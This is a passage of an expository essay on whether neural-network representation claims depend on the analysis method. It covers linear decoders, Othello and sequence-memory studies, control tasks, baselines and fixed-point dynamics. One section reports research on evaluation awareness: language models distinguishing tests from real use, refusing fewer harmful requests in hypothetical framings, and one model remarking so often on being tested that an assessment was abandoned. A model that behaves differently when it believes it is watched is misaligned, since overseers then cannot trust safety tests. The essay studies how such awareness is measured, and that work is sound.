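# Does a claim that a neural network represents a variable depend on the method of analysis?

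## What is claimed when a network is said to represent a variable

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units. Each unit holds a number, called its activity, and passes it to other units through connections whose strengths come from training on examples. Researchers who look inside a trained network often report that its activity "encodes" or "represents" something, such as the mood of a film review or whether a prompt comes from a safety test. A representation claim is a statement that ties some activity in a network to a named variable. Neuroscientists make such claims about brains, and researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI models produce their outputs, make them about software.

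Every claim that a network represents a variable is based on a chosen analysis, and a different analysis of the same network might have led to a different claim. How much that matters depends on why the claims differ. The possible reasons are easier to see in a small network.

### A network that keeps a running total

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time. It computes its state at each step from its previous state and the new input:

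h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

Here h(t) is the state at step t, a list with one number per unit, u(t) is the input at that step, and F is the update rule that the connections implement. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, use this form (with another letter for the input) because it covers any recurrent architecture. The plainest version, which *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes, has three sets of weights. One carries the old state forward, one brings in the input, and one turns the state into an output y:

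h(t+1) = f(A h(t) + B u(t)),  y(t) = C h(t)

The function f is usually fixed and nonlinear, and is applied to each unit's sum. To find A, B and C, the training program runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, works backward to find how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts every weight to reduce it. Nobody specifies what the units should represent, so a claim that a trained network represents a variable is empirical and can be wrong.

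A network's state can be treated as a point in state space, which has one axis per unit. The activity of a two-unit network at any moment is a point on a plane, and the activity of a 500-unit network is a point in 500 dimensions. The point moves as the inputs arrive. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) define the same space for recorded neurons in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* and call it activity space.

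Suppose a two-unit network receives prices one at a time and has to report their total. One solution is to start at (0, 0) and add, for each entry, the price times (0.6, 0.8) plus a fixed step of (−0.8, 0.6). If the entries are an item priced at 2, an item priced at 4 and a coupon worth −1, the state goes to (0.4, 2.2), then (2.0, 6.0), then (0.6, 5.8). Multiplying the first unit by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and adding the results gives 0.36 + 4.64 = 5, the total. Multiplying by −0.8 and 0.6 instead gives 3, the number of entries. Neither unit holds the total by itself. The first unit, for example, is 0.4 after a single item priced at 2 and also after four items whose prices add up to 6. The total lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the count lies along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to it.

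Maheswaranathan and colleagues found something similar in networks that nobody had designed to keep a total. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to label reviews positive or negative, using three collections of reviews, the largest with 500,000 texts from Yelp. The activity of individual units looked impossible to interpret, but in their worked example, two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state over 1,000 test reviews. Words like "amazing" moved the state toward one end of this region, words like "horrible" moved it toward the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. It is natural to describe the network as keeping a running total of favourable and unfavourable words. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends this description to classifiers with more than two categories, where the evidence for N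 classes accumulates in a region of N − 1 dimensions.

### Vehicle and content

The claim "the network keeps a running total of favourable words" is about both some activity inside the network and some property of the text. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define the vehicle as the internal signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode the content, and the content as the task-relevant condition in the world that the vehicle represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the two-unit register, the vehicle is the position of the state along the slanted direction and the content is the price of the basket.

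The same content can be encoded in many ways. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cash register could hold its sum in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. A two-unit network could equally well hold the sum along the direction (0.8, 0.6) in its activation space.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers, in which a feature is sometimes a curve detector inside the model and sometimes the curve in the picture. The distinction matters because a claim can be right about one and wrong about the other. A researcher can find a real direction in state space but be mistaken about what it tracks, or be right that a network tracks the total but wrong about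 which activity tracks it.

The verb "represent" also has more than one meaning. In the weakest usage that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Williams and colleagues define representation more strictly, requiring that the internal state (the "vehicle") have the function of encoding that information.

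### Two kinds of analysis

A coding analysis relates activity to variables outside the network. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of how brains produce movement, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) write this relation as r(t) = f(m₁(t), …, mₙ(t)), where the activity r at a given moment is a function of outside quantities m, such as the position of a limb or the activity of a muscle. With the cash register, a researcher would ring up many baskets, record both units, and work out how their activity depends on the total, or train a decoder, a model that reads the total off the activity. Either result names a variable, so researchers can readily restate it as a claim that the network represents that variable. The simplest form of the analysis ignores order in time, so shuffling the recorded moments would not change the result.

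A dynamical analysis describes how the state changes over time, so the order of the moments is essential. Almani and colleagues write τ dh/dt = f(h(t)) + s(t), where s is the input and τ sets the speed. This is the update equation in continuous time: over a short interval Δ the state changes by roughly (Δ/τ)(f(h) + s), so the new state again depends only on the old state and the input. A researcher who studies the register this way would find out where a price moves the state and whether the state then stays there (at a fixed point) or drifts while the register is idle. The finished description might not include a total. This can be useful when single units respond to mixtures of variables, since, according to Almani and colleagues, some units may represent outside variables while others shape the internal computation. They also concede that this approach makes it less obvious what a large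 dynamical system is computing.

Both analyses can use the same recordings of the same network, so neither inherently has better evidence. They differ in which regularities they reveal and in whether their results must include an outside variable.

### Three ways a claim can depend on the method

This matters in practice for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Safety testers assume that a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gave them reason to worry when it concluded that current models develop "internal representations that distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts" although nobody trained them to. Most language models are transformers, which pass activity up through a stack of layers instead of carrying one state forward, but the activity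 at a layer is still a point in a space with one axis per unit, and researchers make the same kind of claim about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were not reliable.

The way a request is framed changes how at least some models behave. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave one model 2,587 requests in matched versions, one presented as real and the other as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one. A tester therefore has good reason to ask whether a model represents the fact that it is being tested, and needs to know how far the answer depends on the method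 of analysis. The answer could depend on the method in three different ways.

**One method detects a fact that another misses.** Someone who watched only the first unit of the cash register would not find the total, even though it is there. Nayan and colleagues found an example of this when they reworded harmful requests in four ways and measured how often 35 models complied. Counting keywords in the answers revealed one significant effect among 140 combinations of model and wording, while having a language model read the answers revealed 21.

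Heidari and colleagues report a gap of this sort between what a decoder finds in a model's activity and what the model writes. They took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and scored other prompts along the direction given by the average difference in activity. In all six models they studied, the score at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one; guessing gives 0.5.) Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The scores also depended on where the activity was read. In one model, readings from the last word-piece of the prompt were near chance through most of the layers, but averaging over the whole prompt restored the separation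 in the middle layers.

If that reading is right, a tester who relies on a model's silence is using an insensitive measure and can add a more sensitive one. But the reading may be wrong. Prompt by prompt, the decoder's score hardly correlated with written signs of awareness, and in four of the six models the correlation was no better than with a random direction. Adding the decoder's direction to a model's activity did make it mention tests more, which is some evidence for the reading. However, the ordinary prompts came from chat logs and the evaluation prompts from an honesty benchmark, so the two sets differ in many ways besides their purpose.

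**The pattern comes from the method.** For example, a researcher might test a register network that only counts items, using baskets in which everything costs 2. A decoder fitted for the total would get a perfect score, because the total in those baskets is always twice the count. The network's activity is real, but the researcher interprets it as the total only because of the choice of baskets.

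Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed that decoders meant to detect evaluation awareness can detect a prompt's layout instead. Researchers commonly train these decoders to distinguish benchmark questions, which have fixed layouts, from casual chat messages. Devbunova trained one this way on an open model. It labelled 94.5% of ordinary chat requests as evaluation after they were rewritten as benchmark-style problems, but none of the conversational prompts from a test dataset. A new decoder, trained on all four combinations of layout and purpose, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and caught every conversational test prompt. This improvement is less convincing than the original finding, because the new decoder had seen all four sources of prompts in training and could have learned to recognise the sources. The most awkward result for safety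 testers is that neither decoder flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two standard safety benchmarks.

The wording of the prompts that define the direction can similarly undermine a result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of announcing ordinary use, and put all 36 combinations around identical tasks in four models of different sizes. Larger models appeared more aware of being tested with 21 of the combinations and less aware with the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Noël presents this as a finding about the measuring instrument and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

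A tester who relies on such a decoder may flag a user who pastes in a quiz and miss a test written as a chat. Collecting more of the same data won't help. Noël estimates that unlimited test items would raise the reliability of a comparison between models from 0.018 to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, still short of the conventional standard of 0.80. It is more useful to vary whatever the researcher had held fixed, and to withdraw the claim if the pattern disappears.

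**The claim is true only relative to a method.** Suppose that nobody has missed anything and no pattern is spurious. One researcher says that the register represents the total. Another says that each price moves the register's state along a line, and that the state otherwise stays where it is. They agree on every recorded number and every prediction. Arguably, "represents the total" is then true within the first researcher's coding description and has no truth value outside it, much as "the cup is on the left" has no truth value without a viewpoint.

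Philosophers of science call views of this kind perspectivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains the metaphor through vision, where what we see depends partly on our own visual system. A scientific perspective is the body of methods, assumptions and concepts from which scientists make their claims. Williams and colleagues hold a related view about interpretability. They doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts, and would judge a proposed breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

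Realists argue that claims about a thing need not be relative to an instrument just because every instrument picks up only some aspects of it. Charged bodies, on their view, exert forces on one another whatever device registers it. Massimi (2012), in *Scientific perspectivism*, sets out this answer and argues that the usual defences of it are circular, because they rely on bootstrapping, in which a source of knowledge is used to establish its own reliability. Realism is easier to defend about the activity of an artificial network, because a researcher with access to the network can read out every unit and every weight. It is much less clear whether that also settles what the activity represents.

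The safety tester needs to respond to relative truth differently from the other two kinds of dependence. A more precise instrument or better-controlled prompts would change nothing, because the measurements already agree. If both descriptions predict that the model will refuse fewer harmful requests once the signs of a test are gone, the tester can act on that prediction without settling whether the word "represents" applies. Problems arise when a later reader sees the claim that the model "knows" it is being tested and takes it to mean more than the prediction.

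## Testing the claim by tuning and decoding

To test the claim that the cash register represents the total with a coding analysis, a researcher needs a variable (the total), units to record, and a rule about when to record them. The researcher then fits a model that links the activity to the variable, scores it on baskets not used in the fit, and compares the score with what the same procedure gives when the activity carries no information about the variable. The choices made at each step can change the answer.

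The model is usually a linear decoder. It estimates a variable z by multiplying each unit's activity by a weight and adding up the results, plus a constant b:

ẑ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N + b

The fitting program chooses the weights and constant that minimize the squared errors (z − ẑ)² over the training examples. For the register, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of zero recover the total exactly. When the variable is a category, the decoder computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each category and picks the category with the largest result.

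### Choosing the variable

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. Its first-choice move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after.

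The team then fitted decoders to the network's activity to label each square black, white or empty, using 80% of the examples for fitting and the other 20% for testing. Linear decoders mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. Those fitted to an untrained copy of the network were only slightly worse, at 26.7% to 28.9%. Nonlinear decoders (small two-layer networks) mislabelled 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

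Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. On 1,000 test games, linear decoders for the new labels reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. For black and white, linear decoders reached only 75.0% and nonlinear decoders 98.7%.

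Writing a disc's colour as a product explains the gap. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then m × t. If the activity holds m along one direction and t along another, a linear decoder can find either, but it can't compute their product from a weighted sum of the two, as a nonlinear decoder can. This account also fits the 75%. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a decoder that identified every empty square and guessed at random between black and white for the others would score about 76%.

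The failure also depended on the researchers pooling odd- and even-numbered moves. Black plays on the odd-numbered moves, so "black" and "mine" are the same label there. A single linear decoder fitted to both sets of moves had to fail, although separate linear decoders fitted to each set would have found the colours.

Nanda and colleagues point out that the two papers do not contradict each other. There is some reason to prefer their description, because certain attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier moves) draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. But for a year the evidence seemed to show that the network had no linear representation of the board, when it only lacked one under the labels a human spectator would choose.

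### Choosing the units and the moments

A transformer has separate activations for each layer and each token of the prompt, so there may be thousands of places to fit a decoder. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers either assume as a rule of thumb that the middle layers hold the most information, or fit a decoder at every layer, and often at every position, to find the best. The rule of thumb can miss the variable, while a full sweep can falsely suggest that one is present, because the best of several hundred scores will look good by luck alone.

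*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an example of this in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. It tested many directions of variation across the model's layers, and some correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at the usual threshold for significance. The correlations are weak and, according to the paper, would probably disappear after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers who search across layers can get similar protection against false positives by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting the score on another.

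### Fitting a tuning curve or a decoder

The simplest fit is a tuning curve, which gives a single unit's average activity at each value of a variable. For many cells in motor cortex, the curve is roughly a cosine of the direction of movement. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is at specific locations, and grid cells in a nearby region fire when it is at the points of a triangular lattice. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes similar curves in recurrent networks, whose units become grid-like when the network learns to compute its position from its movements and place-like when it learns to reproduce sensory observations.

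A tuning curve averages over everything else that varied during the recording, so it can change when the recording conditions do. The first unit of the cash register equals 0.6 times the total minus 0.8 times the number of entries. In a shop where every item costs 2, the number of entries is half the total, so the unit's activity rises by 0.2 when the total rises by 1, and the unit would seem tuned to large totals. In a shop where every item costs 1, the number of entries equals the total, so the activity falls by 0.2 instead, and the same unit would seem tuned to small totals.

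A decoder that combines both units can separate the total from the count, provided that the baskets vary in both. But the researcher has to decide what form of decoder to allow, and much can depend on that choice. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes recurrent networks of different sizes trained to take in up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its own last output as its next input. Networks of every size repeated between 95% and 100% of test sequences exactly. The network's state must therefore hold the whole sequence by the end of the input.

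In the larger networks, each position in the sequence had its own set of directions, and a linear decoder could recover the symbols. The smallest networks used the same direction for a given symbol wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the vector's magnitude. Csordás and colleagues built a toy version in which the first symbol enters the state at full strength, the second at 0.4 of that strength, the third at 0.16, and so on. The strongest symbol in the state is always the earliest one remaining. The network outputs it, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves the next symbol as the strongest.

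Suppose a researcher wants to know from this state whether the second of three symbols was an A. If it was not, the strength of A in the state is 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16, and if it was, the strength is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56. A linear decoder can only apply a single cut-off to these values, and no single cut-off separates the two sets because they alternate.

The team fitted several decoders to the final state of the trained networks, including one that peels off symbols in order of strength. The results for three sizes of network were:

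| Decoder | 64 units | 128 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 31% | 99% |
| Nonlinear (a small feedforward network) | 4% | 55% | 100% |
| Peeling decoder | 97% | 100% | 100% |

With only the first two rows, a researcher would probably have concluded that the 64-unit network does not represent the sequence, although it repeats sequences almost perfectly. The network's size does not fully explain the poor decoding in those rows, because a linear decoder reached 89% on a 64-unit network trained without the feedback of its own output. The peeling decoder follows the procedure that the network itself appears to use, and editing the state according to the same scheme changed the intended symbol 87% of the time. The objection that a complex decoder may succeed through its own computation, rather than because of what the network represents, is therefore weaker here than usual.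 However, a standard set of decoders would not have led anyone to this design. The team arrived at it only after noticing that the small networks' gates, which control how much new input enters the state, closed gradually and all together.

In the Othello network, changing the variable made the linear decoder work. In this case, no relabelling of the symbols would have helped, and the decoder had to change. A researcher who sees a low score usually cannot tell whether the variable is wrong, the decoder is unsuitable, or the information is absent.

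### Scoring the fit

For a variable with numerical values, the usual score is R², the share of the variable's variation that the decoder accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z̄ is the average value of z. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. The two baskets with totals of 2 and 6 leave the register's first unit at the same value. A decoder that reads only that unit can do no better than output 4 for both baskets, which gives an R² of 0, while a decoder that reads both units scores 1.

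A decoder with many weights can match its training examples by memorising their quirks, so researchers use held-out testing, which scores it on examples it was not fitted to. On such data R² can fall below zero. The score depends heavily on how the held-out examples differ from the rest. Li and colleagues split individual board positions at random, so two positions from one game could end up in the training and test sets, whereas Nanda and colleagues held out whole games. Neither kind of split protects against a confound that runs through all the data, such as baskets in which everything costs 2. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists details of the fitting that can also change a decoder's results, such as the optimiser, the penalty on large weights, when training stops and how unequal categories are handled.

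Mutual information avoids the choice of a decoder altogether. It measures how much the activity R reduces uncertainty about a variable A:

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

H(A) is the entropy of A, or its uncertainty in bits, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. If the two baskets above are equally likely, H(A) is 1 bit. The first unit of the register provides 0 bits about the total, and both units together provide the full bit. The 64-unit network of Csordás and colleagues would also score highly, because its state almost completely determines which sequence it saw.

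*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that decoding is a way of estimating mutual information, so researchers should always use the most accurate decoder available, however complex. The paper accepts the surprising implication that a language model's activity carries exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. No computation on a sentence can add information about its grammar, and the paper argues that the model's computation loses none.

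That makes mutual information a poor basis for most representation claims. Anyone who says that a network represents parts of speech presumably means that it does something with the text that a photograph of the page does not. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) explains that the relation between activity and variable can be arbitrarily complex without affecting mutual information. It instead uses V-information, which counts only what a chosen class of decoders can extract. This is more useful, but it brings back the choice of decoder that mutual information was supposed to remove. By this measure, linear decoders can extract almost nothing from the 64-unit network, while peeling decoders can extract nearly the whole sequence.

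### Comparing with baselines

An accuracy of 75% in decoding Othello squares is less impressive given that calling every square empty would score 53%, and always picking the most likely label for each square at each stage of the game would score 61.8%. The same network before training is often a harder baseline to beat, because even random weights preserve much of the information in the input.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found an extreme case. One of the variables they trained networks to report was the value of a single input unit, and a linear decoder could recover it with at least 98% accuracy from a layer near the output of an untrained network. Baselines can also be wrong. Nanda and colleagues give 37% as the best linear accuracy on an untrained Othello network, but Li and colleagues'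 error rates imply about 73%. Always guessing the same answer would score higher than 37%, so 73% is probably the better baseline.

With enough units, a random network can allow a linear decoder to recover a variable as well as a trained network does. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated points on a square, scrambled their two coordinates with a fixed nonlinear transformation, and passed the result through small networks. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear decoder recovered the original coordinates with an R² close to 1, whether or not the network had been trained. The team then reversed the regression, predicting the activity from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for a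 random one. The coordinates could be decoded from the random network but explained little of the variation in its activity. A low reverse R² does not rule out a representation, however, because a variable encoded faithfully along a curve would also score low, as Kutluozen and colleagues note.

Hewitt and Liang worried that a decoder with enough weights might learn to solve a task by itself, in which case its accuracy would not be evidence about the activity it was given. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they propose also fitting the same decoder to a control task with no linguistic content. To check a decoder for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. The decoder can get these tags right only by memorising the tag for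 each word. They define selectivity as the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers. A linear decoder and a nonlinear one seemed equally good at identifying parts of speech, with 97.2% and 97.3% accuracy. On the random tags, the linear decoder scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. The nonlinear decoder could therefore have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently. The first had slightly better accuracy for parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

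High selectivity does not prove as much as researchers sometimes assume, because the control score depends on the network as well as on the decoder. A decoder can memorise random tags only if the activity identifies the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the activity "genuinely encodes the target property". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with the control score when it tested a new kind of decoder, which scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective decoder in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

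A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was built for. Assigning random tags to words can identify decoders that memorise words, but it would not have identified the evaluation-awareness decoders that responded to a prompt's layout. A control for those decoders should give each layout a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this approach to position. Its decoders predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every position a random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main decoders beat the shuffled version. For numerical variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles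 the target values ten times and reports how far the decoder's error falls below the average error on the shuffled data.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) deal with known shortcuts more directly in *Conditional probing*. They give the decoder the baseline information, such as the identity of the word, and measure what the network's activity adds. Using this method, they found that parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

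### Decodable information that nothing uses

Even a decoder that beats every baseline shows only that the recorded activity contains information about the variable. Neuroscientists have often inferred from successful decoding that the brain region represents the decoded variable. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

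They first give the strongest argument for it. Neurons downstream of a brain region receive its activity and, to a first approximation, add it up with different weights. A linear decoder does the same. If a linear decoder can extract some information, the downstream neurons could extract it too, so the information is in a form that the brain can use. A nonlinear decoder might extract information that no neuron could, so neuroscientists distrust nonlinear decoders.

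Ritchie and colleagues object that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Researchers using brain scans could decode the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early visual area, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which V5/MT+ lacks, appears to explain the result. Failed decoding can be just as misleading. Researchers could not use scans of the face areas at the front of a macaque's temporal lobe to decode whose face the animal saw, although recordings from single neurons there show that the cells strongly represent the face's identity.

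Part of this argument applies only to brain scanners, which average over large numbers of neurons, because a researcher can read every unit of an artificial network. The rest applies to artificial networks too, as the cash register shows. A linear decoder recovers the number of entries with an R² of 1, but the display shows only the total, and the update adds the same amounts whatever the count is. The count would pass every test so far, even though nothing the register does depends on it.

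"False" may be too strong, since information that no decoder could extract cannot be represented, and a successful decoder at least shows that the information can be extracted. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim of representation alongside other evidence. They think a link between the activity and behaviour would help, but only if it is explained by a plausible model of how the brain reads the activity. In some experiments, for example, people classified an image faster when the activity it caused lay further from the decoder's boundary between categories, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts. For artificial networks, an intervention is the more direct test.

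### Variables that matter but hardly show

Researchers often start without a particular variable in mind and search the network's activity for its most prominent patterns. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that such searches favour simple variables over complex ones that the network computes equally well.

Their main example is a small feedforward network from the 2024 experiments. It received 32 binary inputs and learned to output two variables, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). It output both with perfect accuracy on new inputs. To compare the variables' prominence, the team used each one to predict the activity in the last layer before the output, much as Kutluozen and colleagues did with their reverse R². The easy variable explained over 50% of the variance in that activity, and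 the hard one about 5%.

This distorts principal component analysis. The method finds the direction in state space along which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers commonly plot the first two components and ignore the rest. For this network, that plot shows two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy variable, and no trace of the hard variable. When the team deleted everything except the first two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy variable but fell to chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

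Measures that compare two networks have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis takes a set of inputs, computes the distance between the states that each pair of inputs produces, and checks whether pairs that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. When variables are independent, each contributes to the average squared distance in proportion to its share of the variance. The easy variable therefore accounts for about half of it and the hard one about a twentieth. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained only on hard variables can look more similar to networks that compute easy variables from the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard variables. Replacing distance with the angle between states produced similar results.

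The bias has at least two causes. Networks learn easy variables first, and training on the hard variable first narrows the gap between the two. There are also more ways to compute a hard variable, which spreads its effects over more directions. The pattern is common, but in some image networks in the 2024 experiments, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour did, although colour was easier to learn. Ignoring variance does not solve the problem, because many low-variance directions are just noise.

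A decoder for the hard variable would have worked, because the network's own output is a weighted sum of the same activity, but a researcher would have had to know to look for that variable. The few directions that made the running total easy to see in the film-review networks left out about 10% of the variation. The hard variable in Lampinen and colleagues' network accounted for at most about half that share, so an analysis limited to a few directions could miss a variable like it.

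## Testing the claim by dynamics

Decoding the total from the cash register right after each sale does not show whether the register would still hold that total an hour later. A researcher can find out from the update rule by holding the input constant, finding the states that the rule then leaves unchanged, working out what happens to nearby states, and relating the result to something outside the network.

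### Finding the fixed points

When the input stays at a constant value u, a fixed point is a state h* for which F(h*, u) = h*. Some fixed points are easy to find, because a network left to run often settles at one. Others are unstable. The slightest disturbance sends the state away, so the network never settles there, but they can still affect where it goes. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, look for both kinds by minimising

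q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²

The expression between the bars is the change that one step would make to the state, and the bars give its length. So q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak liken q to kinetic energy because it is half the square of the state's speed. They wrote it for continuous time; this version is for networks that update in steps. A program starts from some state and adjusts it until q stops decreasing. Different starting states can lead to different fixed points, so the program has to run many times, usually from states that the network visited while doing its task.

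A network with a single unit is enough to show what the search finds. Suppose its update rule is

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t))

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, the unit has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. From any positive state it moves to 0.957, and from any negative state to −0.957, so it can store one bit. A pulse of 3 takes it from −0.957 to 0.795, and over the next few steps it climbs to 0.957 and stays there. A pulse of 1 takes it only to −0.724, and it falls back. The unstable fixed point at 0 is the boundary between the two outcomes.

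### Reading the eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point, the update rule is approximately linear and is described by a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next activity per small change in unit j's present activity. If the state starts at a small displacement δ from the fixed point, the displacement is about Jδ after one step and J²δ after two.

An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J stretches or shrinks a displacement without turning it, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. After n steps, a displacement along that direction has been through n such multiplications and is λⁿ times its original length. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which means that the state also rotates, but their size still determines whether the displacement grows or shrinks.)

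If the size of an eigenvalue λ is below 1, displacements in the corresponding direction decay. With λ = 0.5, only 0.1% of a displacement is left after ten steps. With λ = 0.99, 90% is left after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. If λ is exactly 1, the displacement stays, so the network stores how far it was pushed. If the size is above 1, small displacements grow until the linear approximation no longer holds. In continuous time, the dividing line is a real part of 0 instead of a size of 1.

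A fixed point is a point attractor if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in size. The state returns to it after any small push, so a network with several point attractors can store only which one it is at. The one-unit network has point attractors at 0.957 and −0.957, where the eigenvalue is about 0.17, but not at 0, where it is 2. A saddle has some eigenvalues above 1 in size and some below, so the state approaches it from some directions and leaves in others. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points, each with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and eigenvalues below 1 in size in every other direction. It can store a continuous quantity.

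When idle, the cash register leaves its state unchanged, so both eigenvalues are 1 and it preserves the total and the count equally well. Suppose a faulty register halves the count's component of the state at every idle step but leaves the total's component alone. Its eigenvalues are 1 along the total's direction, (0.6, 0.8), and 0.5 along the count's direction, (−0.8, 0.6), so the total's direction is a line attractor. In a shop where the register is never idle, a decoder would recover the total and the count perfectly from either register, and only the eigenvalues would show that the count decays in the faulty one during idle steps.

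### Three bits in a thousand units

The flip-flop task requires a network to store several bits at once. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero, with an occasional brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output had to take the sign of the latest pulse and keep it, regardless of what arrived on the other two inputs. The network therefore had to be able to remember any of eight combinations of signs, one at a time.

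With the inputs set to zero, a search from 600 states the network had passed through found 26 fixed points. Eight were point attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. A state that starts just beside one of these saddles moves to one attractor or another, depending on the side. The remaining two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

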